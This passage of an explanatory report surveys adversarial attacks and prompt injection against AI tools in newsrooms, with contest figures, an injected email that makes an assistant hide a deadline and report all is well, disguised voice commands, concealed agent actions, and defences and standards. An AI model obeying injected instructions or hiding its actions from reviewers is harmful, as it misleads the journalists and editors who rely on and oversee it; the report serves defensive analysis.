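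The attack worked less well when the added speech was quiet. Sixteen people listened to clips with the voice at various volumes. At the lowest volume, they did not notice it in 77.3% of ratings, but it raised the attack's success rate on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B only from 18.3% to 21.9%. At a volume where the success rate reached 32.3%, they noticed the voice in 69.6% of ratings, though they seldom understood every word. A person checking a clip by ear would therefore usually notice the voice in the stronger attacks.

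It isn't clear how many of these errors are prompt injection. A model is often right to use facts stated by a narrator, and a summary of a news report would be useless if it ignored the commentary. A model that accepts a false statement has failed to weigh its sources, as a careless human editor might, which is different from following a command in the soundtrack. Chen and Ghadiyaram leave separating the two failures to later work.

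Their test of content moderation used text that was closer to a command. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B whether YouTube videos were harmful, after adding a sentence that called the video safe and told the model which label to return. The share of harmful videos it recognised fell from 26.2% to 8.0%. Adding a few reassuring keywords instead lowered it only to 20.4%. The model was a poor moderator even without the added sentence, and the sentence also made it label fewer harmless videos as harmful, so the effect was not specific to harmful videos. For an archive, the result would still be a wrong tag chosen by the uploader.

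A model may treat a false answer as confirmed if it appears in both the soundtrack and the picture. On MMA-Bench's questions about the picture, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave the attacker's answer 24.3% of the time when it appeared in speech alone, 50.3% when it appeared in text alone and 83.1% when it appeared in both. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below 2% in all three cases. In the newsroom chain, one uploader supplies the soundtrack, subtitles and picture, so their agreement is no evidence that a claim is true.

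### When the model can act

If a model only writes summaries, the worst that injected instructions can produce is a bad summary. Many newsroom assistants are meant to do more, and a language model that can operate other software, usually called an agent, can act on the same instructions. RadioInfo Africa's *Protecting Broadcast Systems from AI Attacks* describes how an assistant with access to a publishing system, archive or schedule might delete material, reveal confidential information or push false output into production. These examples are hypothetical and draw on a report by Akamai, which sells security services.

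The best measurements come from a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools such as email or shopping software (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.1%) and agents that wrote code (2.5%).

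In one scenario that could easily apply to a newsroom inbox, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and one of the messages is a fake advertisement containing an instruction. If the attack succeeds, the assistant marks an email about an important deadline as read, leaves it out of the summary and tells the user that everything is fine.

Dziemian and colleagues call the success rates in their contest an upper bound, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. That is reasonable as regards the attacker's knowledge, but the rates are far too low for a finished attack, because they also count all the failed drafts. A real attacker would test drafts on the same commercial model and send only the version that worked. When the researchers reran successful attacks on Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again against the same model.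 The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

Other published figures show how much depends on the number of attempts. In The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a test by the security firm Gray Swan gives that model a failure rate of 4.7% for one attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

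1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

which comes to 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The reported figures were 33.6% and 63%. Some scenarios evidently held out however often the attacker tried, while others gave way quickly.

Later models have done better on some tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an improvement from one Claude model to the next, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers OpenAI's own results. VentureBeat took its figures for an earlier Claude model from Anthropic's documentation.

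| Model and test | Attempts | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Same, without safeguards | up to 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Same, with safeguards | up to 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | up to 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan test | up to 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
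| GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks in outside content | average | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

OpenAI's model failed on only about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat, so it was far more vulnerable to attacks hidden in outside material. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, but Anthropic published that result about its own product, and it covers a browser rather than video. Results vary greatly between settings. Claude Opus 4.6 never failed in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts.

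Gray Swan has run several more rounds of its contest in 2026, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Repeated rounds matter because a fixed list of attacks soon becomes a poor test of new models.

Live sound is a further risk for reporters who talk to an assistant in the field. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed disguised commands into a user's speech and tested 11 voice agents with simulated tools. Gemini 3 Pro followed the commands in 69.1% of cases on average. Some of the commands were ultrasonic and would be lost in an ordinary video file. Others were in a foreign language or a dialect the user might not understand, and those could reach a newsroom in a clip without technical effort.

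### Marking the material and warning the model

The simplest defence is to mark outside material as untrusted and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists Microsoft's version, called spotlighting, among that company's defences. Lu and colleagues tested two plain warnings alongside stronger methods, but did not test spotlighting itself. The first three columns show how often the model carried out the inserted command, and the last shows accuracy on videos without one.

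| Defence | Images | Videos | Recordings | Accuracy on clean videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 28.2% | 12.6% | 37.6% |
| General warning about injection | 10.7% | 26.9% | 27.9% | 37.0% |
| Order to ignore instructions in the material | 31.5% | 32.9% | 28.0% | 36.1% |
| Random noise added to the material | 7.6% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| Training on injected examples | 2.3% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 37.2% |
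| ARGUS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 37.6% |

The general warning helped with images, barely helped with videos and more than doubled the attack's success on recordings. Lu and colleagues suspect that such warnings draw the model's attention to the text it should ignore. Chen and Ghadiyaram's reminder lowered the success rate of misleading speech on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B only from 60.6% to 58.8%. Larger models may respond better to warnings, but on this evidence newsrooms should not rely on warnings alone.

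### Training and steering

Training worked much better in the first study than in the second, where it only reduced the attack's success rate to 52.0%. This is probably because the first study tested commands and the second tested statements. A model can learn never to follow commands in a soundtrack, but not to disbelieve everything the soundtrack contains.

ARGUS works inside the model. Lu and colleagues recorded its internal numbers, a, while it followed either the user or the inserted command, and trained a simple linear classifier to tell the two apart. It was almost always right. If w is the list of weights in that classifier, pointing towards "following the attacker", the defence shifts the numbers the other way:

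a′ = a − α · w / ‖w‖

Here α sets the size of the push. Too large a push makes the model worse at its intended task, so ARGUS intervenes only when an initial check detects an injection, and it searches for a direction that does little harm to that task. The method adds a few milliseconds per item, but it needs access to the model's internals, which newsrooms renting a commercial model do not have.

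The near-zero rates also come from an easy test, in which every item contained the same kind of command with the same opening and nobody adapted the attack to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks get past published defences of this sort, and Dziemian and colleagues make the same point about defences with a claimed attack success rate of zero.

Companies also add separate filters. Anthropic reports that improved safeguards cut successful attacks on its browser agent from 8.0% to 1.4% with Claude Opus 4.5. The attacker in that test could adapt and had 100 attempts per environment, so the figure is more convincing than one from a fixed list of attacks.

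To detect disguised speech, Liu and colleagues separate overlapping voices and check whether the command comes from the same speaker as the rest. They report detection accuracy of up to 96%, but more false alarms when several people talk. These false alarms would be a nuisance in a newsroom, where street interviews and panel discussions are common.

### Limiting what the model can do

NIST advises assuming that injections will sometimes work and limiting the consequences. One way is to use several models with different permissions. In the flooded-bridge case, one model could read the clip and fill in a form with the place, the date and a short description, with no access to any other software. A second model could file the clip in the archive using only the place and date, after ordinary software had checked that the place was real and the date valid. The description would go to an editor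 and never to the second model.

Microsoft's FIDES takes a similar approach by tracking where each piece of information came from and blocking actions that depend on untrusted sources. PYMNTS describes this as a deterministic safeguard, meaning that it follows fixed rules and doesn't depend on a model detecting the attack. This is an advantage over warnings and training, but an assistant that can't act on incoming material is also less useful for handling it.

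No such rule can protect the summary, because a summary has to depend on the clip. An injection can still make it false or incomplete, even if the model has no tools. RadioInfo Africa advises giving a transcription agent fewer permissions than other agents. That would stop the agent from deleting the archive, but not from passing on a poisoned transcript.

### Approval before publication

Dziemian and colleagues' contest gives some idea of what an editor would catch, because an attack usually counted only if the model's final reply gave no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those an automatic judge found no sign of the attack in the reply. For Claude Opus 4.5, the second figure was about 24%. An editor who read only the replies would therefore have missed roughly half of Gemini's harmful actions and a quarter of Claude's,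 though a human might catch more or fewer than the automatic judge did.

Approval has to come before the action, and it works best when the editor sees the action itself, such as the exact text and the page it will appear on, rather than the model's description of it. For a summary, the editor needs the clip as well as the text. A false claim about the bridge is easy to check against the pictures, but an omission is harder to notice because nothing in the summary points to what is missing.

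Human review is weakest for tags and other metadata. An editor may well read every summary before publication, but hardly anyone approves archive labels one by one. Software could hold back clips whose transcript, subtitles or on-screen text contain sentences addressed to a model, and send them to a person to check. A determined attacker would find wording that gets through, so this would mainly catch clumsier attempts.

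## Recorded attacks, defences and testing rules

As of October 2026, there appears to be no public record of an adversarial example disrupting the work of a broadcaster, studio or news agency. Researchers carried out the attacks on Google's video tagger, YouTube's Content ID and the commercial translators. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no disruption has occurred. A successful attack on an archive may leave no trace except a wrong tag or an empty transcript, and a company that discovers one has little reason to announce it.

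### What the incident records contain

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with industry has added more than 20 case studies and a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. They thank 16 organisations, including five banks and several security companies but no broadcasters, studios or publishers. Outsiders can propose cases, so any shortage of media cases may result as much from few media organisations contributing as from few being attacked.

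MITRE's ATLAS also defines evasion broadly. Its *Evade AI Model* entry covers both altered data that a model fails to identify and deepfakes that fool a model designed to receive authentic data. A forged interview that got past a newsroom's detector could therefore count as evasion even without an added perturbation.

*Case Studies Page*, a list that preceded ATLAS, has eleven entries, and none names a media organisation. The entry closest to media work is an attack on the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran, which Wallace and colleagues targeted in a 2020 experiment.

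One recorded incident involves real attackers and a working classifier, though outside media. Phishing sites imitate the login pages of well-known companies, and security firms use machine learning to detect them. According to PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, adversarial examples turned up in the logs of one such commercial detector. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues examined such pages in their 2022 paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* and found that the attackers had used simple tricks that required no mathematics, such as altering company logos by hand. The nearest equivalent in media is the misspelt abuse that commenters write to get past moderation filters.

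Attacking a media company is often easier with login credentials than with adversarial inputs. Someone with an editor's password can rewrite a caption directly, without fooling the speech recogniser. IBC reports a sharp increase in attacks that use such credentials. The Motion Picture Association's content security programme issued more alerts in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025, though alerts aren't a count of successful break-ins.

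### The invented newsroom

In *Roadmap on AI Technologies & Applications for the Media Industry*, Levacher (2022) gives a detailed fictional account of an attack on a newsroom, written for AI4Media, the project behind the Deutsche Welle evaluation. A journalist called Jane receives photographs that appear to show two authoritarian leaders at a secret meeting, and her agency's deepfake detector accepts them as genuine. A sister agency using the same software finds that they are fake. The agencies then learn that hackers have been tampering with the models at nearly every agency in their consortium for months.

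The hackers in the story changed the models and not the photographs, so even the attack it describes isn't an adversarial example. Defences against altered pictures would do little to stop an intruder who can rewrite the model, yet Levacher blames the agencies for not installing the latest adversarial defences.

Most of Levacher's shorter scenarios also concern attacks other than adversarial inputs. Attackers poison a text or speech generator so that it produces hate speech, or copy the private model that a studio uses to cut trailers. In another scenario, a poisoned advertising model places an oil company's advertisement beside a report on that company's oil spill. Only the scenario about manipulating recommendation engines might involve adversarial inputs. The scenarios may help a newsroom plan an exercise, but they shouldn't be cited as real incidents.

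### Would an attacker bother?

The title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper implies that computing a gradient is worthwhile only if nothing simpler achieves the result an attacker wants. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, examined this question for the US military. They concluded that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk than academic research implies, because cheaper methods often work better.

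Their experiment with sound seems to support this. They measured how often a speaker identification model named the right person after various changes to recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers.

| Change to the recording | Speaker correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini and Wagner's perturbation | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Even a 10% reduction in the sampling rate did considerable damage, although Zhang and colleagues say that people can't hear the difference.

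However, the comparison understates the calculated attack. Carlini and Wagner's method computes a perturbation against a speech-to-text model, but Zhang and colleagues tested the result on a speaker identification model. The attacker's best case would be a perturbation computed for the speaker identification model itself, although Zhang and colleagues present their test as the best case. When they used the method for its original purpose, they confirmed the 100% success rate, and each second of audio took about one minute of computing.

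The study's general conclusion also depends on attackers having to break into a network to alter data digitally, which is rarely necessary in media work. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an enemy who had broken into a military network could do worse things than alter data, so they concentrated on physical methods such as large printed patterns, which often failed when the size of the image changed. Newsrooms accept clips from outside, so a sender can alter the file digitally before submitting it.

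For the same reason, their advice to compare several kinds of sensor is less useful to broadcasters. It is hard for an attacker to fool a camera, a radar and a radio receiver at once, but a newsroom usually gets the picture and the sound from the same uploader.

Secrecy may also hinder an attacker less than expected. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 that labelled 73% of images correctly. A gradient-sign attack reduced this to 8% when the attacker had the weights, and to 18% when the attacker knew neither the model's design nor its training data. They suggest that the attacker's substitute model closely resembled the target because CIFAR-10 is so uniform, so a tagger trained on a broadcaster's own archive might gain more from secrecy.

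An attack takes less computing time per clip when it can be reused. Carlini and Wagner needed about an hour for every clip, so 1,000 clips would take 1,000 hours. A muting segment for Whisper took at most 8.4 hours to compute, or about 30 seconds per clip across 1,000 clips. Someone who receives the finished sound file needs no computing and hardly any skill to use it. When a model's weights are public, an attacker can prepare such a file without querying the newsroom's system.

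Zhang and colleagues noticed that the gap was closing. During their project, other researchers published FAKEBOB, an attack on speaker recognition that needs only queries. It succeeded in 34% to 68% of transfer tests and 70% to 100% of tests through a loudspeaker, though loudspeaker tests usually take place in a quiet room with the microphone close by. Zhang and colleagues also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that those papers included only the best examples.

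The effort needed to hand-craft perturbations is a good reason to expect few of them, but newsrooms are still at risk from other attacks and will probably meet the easiest ones first. Typing an instruction to a summariser or speeding up a song takes almost no effort, and lying to a reporter is easier than most of the attacks in the research literature.

### Why a defence can look stronger than it is

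One successful example proves that an attack can work, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that a defence works, because the tester may have chosen the wrong attack.

Suppose that a newsroom rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before its tagger reads a frame. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value as it was, so the gradient through this step is zero. Projected gradient descent then computes

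xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(0)) = xₜ

and never moves from where it started. A tester who stops here will report that the defence defeated the attack.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient, as Carlini and Wagner did with MP3 compression, and the attack can then make progress again. The rounding may even help the attacker. It turns 7 into 0 and 9 into 16, so a change of two brightness levels can reach the tagger as a change of 16.

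Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner called this problem "obfuscated gradients" in 2018. They examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven depended on it. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

Defences should be tested with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested, but researchers have little incentive to find an attack that defeats their own defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 published defences whose inventors had already attempted adaptive tests. No standard attack would have been enough, so for each defence they worked out why earlier attacks had failed and changed the loss or the search accordingly. Levacher likewise warns that judging a defence takes careful analysis and adaptive attacks.

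A reader can spot some weak tests without repeating them. One warning sign is an adaptive attack that does worse than an ordinary one, as in Prescott and colleagues' first attempt on neural codecs. Another is a success rate that levels off at, for example, 60% as the limit on the size of the change grows. The rate should approach 100%, because an attacker with no limit can replace the whole picture, so the attack is probably failing to find changes that would work.

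### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training, the min-max method described in the opening section, has held up under this kind of scrutiny better than most defences. It is slow because it has to search for the most harmful perturbations during training. With seven steps of projected gradient descent, each batch of examples needs seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the training itself, about eight times the usual work. Levacher mentions research on making this faster. With fewer steps, however, the model may learn to resist only a weak attack, as Mądry and colleagues found.

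Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, because projected gradient descent can miss the most harmful perturbation, and a better search may find it later. The model also learns to withstand only the kinds of change it was trained on. A tagger trained against pixel shifts of 4/255 may still fail when someone inserts a whole picture of a car. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images, as it did in Bunzel's comparison of ImageNet models.

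### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

Randomised smoothing reduces accuracy somewhat but provides a mathematical guarantee. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter set out the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

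Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If p is more than one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean norm smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 97.7% it is 2, so noise of σ = 0.25, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, gives R = 0.5.

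This works because noisy copies of the original image and of the attacker's version form two clouds that overlap heavily when the images are close together. If the network gives nearly all of the first cloud one label, it must give most of the second cloud the same label. In the worst case, the boundary between two labels is flat and at right angles to the perturbation, and moving the image by R reduces the top label's share to exactly 50%. The calculation uses no property of the network except p, so the guarantee holds against every attack within the limit, including those not yet invented.

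Cohen and colleagues guaranteed a correct label at R = 0.5 for 49% of the ImageNet images they tested. With the same amount of noise, the smoothed classifier labelled about 67% of images correctly when there was no attack, compared with roughly 76% for an ordinary network of the same type.

The guarantee also covers only small changes. A Euclidean norm of 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a frame, allows each value to change by about 0.0013, a third of one brightness level. An attacker who can shift every value by 4/255 can make a change with a Euclidean norm of about 6.1, twelve times the guaranteed limit.

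Proving the guarantee takes a lot of computing because the software has to estimate p from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, which limits R to 0.62 when σ = 0.25. With 100,000 copies the limit rises to 0.95, so a hundred times as much computing extends the guarantee by about half. Even with 1,000 copies per frame, an archive that tags one frame a second would have to classify 3.6 million images for each hour of video.

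### Images, sound and text

Both methods have been most successful with images, where the model outputs a single label and there is an obvious way to measure small changes. The mathematics of smoothing doesn't depend on the medium, so it can also protect a sound classifier that outputs one label, such as a detector of AI-generated music.

A transcript is harder to protect because most of the noisy copies must produce the same whole sentence. If each word in a copy has an independent 95% chance of being transcribed correctly, a 10-word sentence comes out perfectly 60% of the time and a 20-word sentence only 36% of the time. At 36%, the correct transcript has no majority, so the formula gives no guarantee. Raphael Olivier and Bhiksha Raj addressed this in 2021 by aligning the transcripts and voting word by word. In tests, their recogniser withstood adaptive attacks that used inaudible noise,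 but those tests do not prove that it is robust.

For text, the software can replace words at random with synonyms instead of adding noise. Mao Ye, Chengyue Gong and Qiang Liu used this in *SAFER* (2020) to obtain guarantees for text classifiers. The guarantees cover only substitutions on a fixed list, not misspellings or invisible characters.

| Material | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing |
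|---|---|---|
| Images | Works within the limit used in training, at a cost in accuracy | Guarantee for single labels, but only for small changes |
| Speech transcription | Lowers error rates considerably, though adaptive attacks still make captions unusable | Helps in tests, without a guarantee for the whole transcript |
| Text classification | Training on random word changes stops many known attacks | Guarantee for listed synonyms only |

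Neither method deals with a prompt injection in plain language, which has no size limit for a guarantee to refer to.

### What the guidance asks for

SMPTE's report on artificial intelligence is the guidance written specifically for media engineers. SMPTE's *Engineering Reports* lists model risks, risk management and security among the additions to the 2025 edition. Digital Production's *SMPTE updates its AI report* lists data poisoning, jailbreaking (persuading a model to ignore its safety rules) and leaks of intellectual property among the risks the report covers. Neither this summary nor NewscastStudio's mentions adversarial examples, though short news items may not list every risk. SMPTE (2025) describes the report as background for media professionals, so it isn't a standard that a product can pass or fail.

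According to Digital Production, the report recommends a zero trust architecture, in which AI agents have to authenticate even to each other. The approach comes from MovieLabs, a technology venture of the big Hollywood studios. MovieLabs' *Announcing Zero Trust Recommended Practices* assumes that intruders are already inside the network and requires explicit authorisation for every activity. These rules would limit the damage a hijacked newsroom assistant could do. They don't protect a tagging model from a misleading clip, because verifying a file's sender doesn't show how its pixels will affect a model, and a trusted freelancer may well forward a clip from a stranger.

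NewscastStudio reports that SMPTE and its partners think standards might be useful for benchmarks of media-specific AI tasks. This suggests the industry has no agreed robustness test yet. SMPTE has also begun work on a standard for AI model metadata, which could be a sensible place to record the results of such a test.

The NIST taxonomy provides a common vocabulary and describes the limits of widely used defences. It is voluntary, and Vassilev and colleagues deliberately give no advice on how much risk an organisation should accept. A broadcaster can use it to specify what kind of attack a supplier should test against, but it sets no pass mark.

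ETSI, a European standards organisation, has published surveys of the same field. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) lists evasion among the main types of attack. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) divides defences into those that strengthen the model and those that work with any model, and cites Athalye's and Tramèr's work on broken defences. The report describes methods and their limitations but doesn't require anyone to use them.

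CEN-CENELEC is preparing a European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, titled *Artificial intelligence*. The draft went out for formal comment on 7 May 2026 and its wording may still change before publication, planned for January 2027. Its section on adversarial testing covers choosing the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating what the attacker is assumed to know. Another clause covers acceptance criteria. The draft also lets a supplier use alternative measures where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, provided the supplier justifies this in the documentation.

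### Whether the AI Act reaches media tools

CEN-CENELEC wrote the draft to support Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, output or performance. The article names adversarial examples. Article 15 covers only high-risk systems, although in 2022 Levacher described the proposed law as though this requirement would apply to AI systems in general.

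Most media tools aren't high-risk under the Act. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, education, border control and law enforcement, but not tagging video, transcribing speech, subtitling, matching music, summarising news or detecting deepfakes for fact-checkers.

Some systems are likely exceptions. The list includes systems that identify people remotely by comparing their faces or voices with a database, so an archive tool that names everyone in a crowd may qualify. Software that screens job applicants for a broadcaster may also qualify, although it isn't used to make programmes. Systems intended to influence how people vote are also high-risk, but ordinary election reporting isn't intended to do that.

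The Act also requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. A newsroom that uses such a model for summaries may benefit indirectly. But the testing is meant to find systemic risks, and it wouldn't show whether a sentence in a subtitle file can change the summary in the newsroom's own software.

Most media tools, then, will get a robustness test only if a customer asks for one. The draft standard may help, because CEN-CENELEC says it can also apply to systems that aren't high-risk. A broadcaster could write the standard's testing clauses into a contract.

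### What a useful test would report

Levacher suggests a certificate for each model that lists the attacks it has been tested against, the resulting drop in accuracy and the defences in use. This is a good start, but a model could get an impressive certificate if its defences were tested only against old attacks. The certificate should also state what the attacker knew, how many queries the attacker could make, and whether the attacker took the defence into account.

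The test should cover the whole path from upload to result, on recordings like those the newsroom receives, with the thresholds it will really use. For a speech recogniser with a protective filter, a supplier could report the word error rate and the share of empty transcripts for each of these inputs:

| Input | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|
| Unaltered clips, filter off | Ordinary performance |
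| Unaltered clips, filter on | What the filter costs every day |
| Random noise or a small speed change | Whether cheap damage works as well as a calculated attack |
| A published attack, used unchanged | Protection against ready-made perturbations |
| A new attack designed to defeat the filter | Protection against an attacker who knows about it |

Averages can hide the most serious failures, so the report should separately count errors that change the meaning. It should also say whether people noticed the altered recordings when they didn't know which ones to look for.

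The number of attempts matters, particularly when none succeeds. If an attack fails all 20 times, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 300 failures, the upper limit is 1%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, so 300 versions of the same three clips wouldn't count as 300 independent attempts.

A buyer needs to know which version of the model the supplier tested and when. Zhang and colleagues point out that once owners discover a specific attack, they can often retrain the model against it quickly, but that attacks meant to hide something are designed to go unnoticed. A newsroom could test how quickly it would notice such an attack by adding a few altered clips to its normal uploads and timing how long it takes someone to report an empty transcript.
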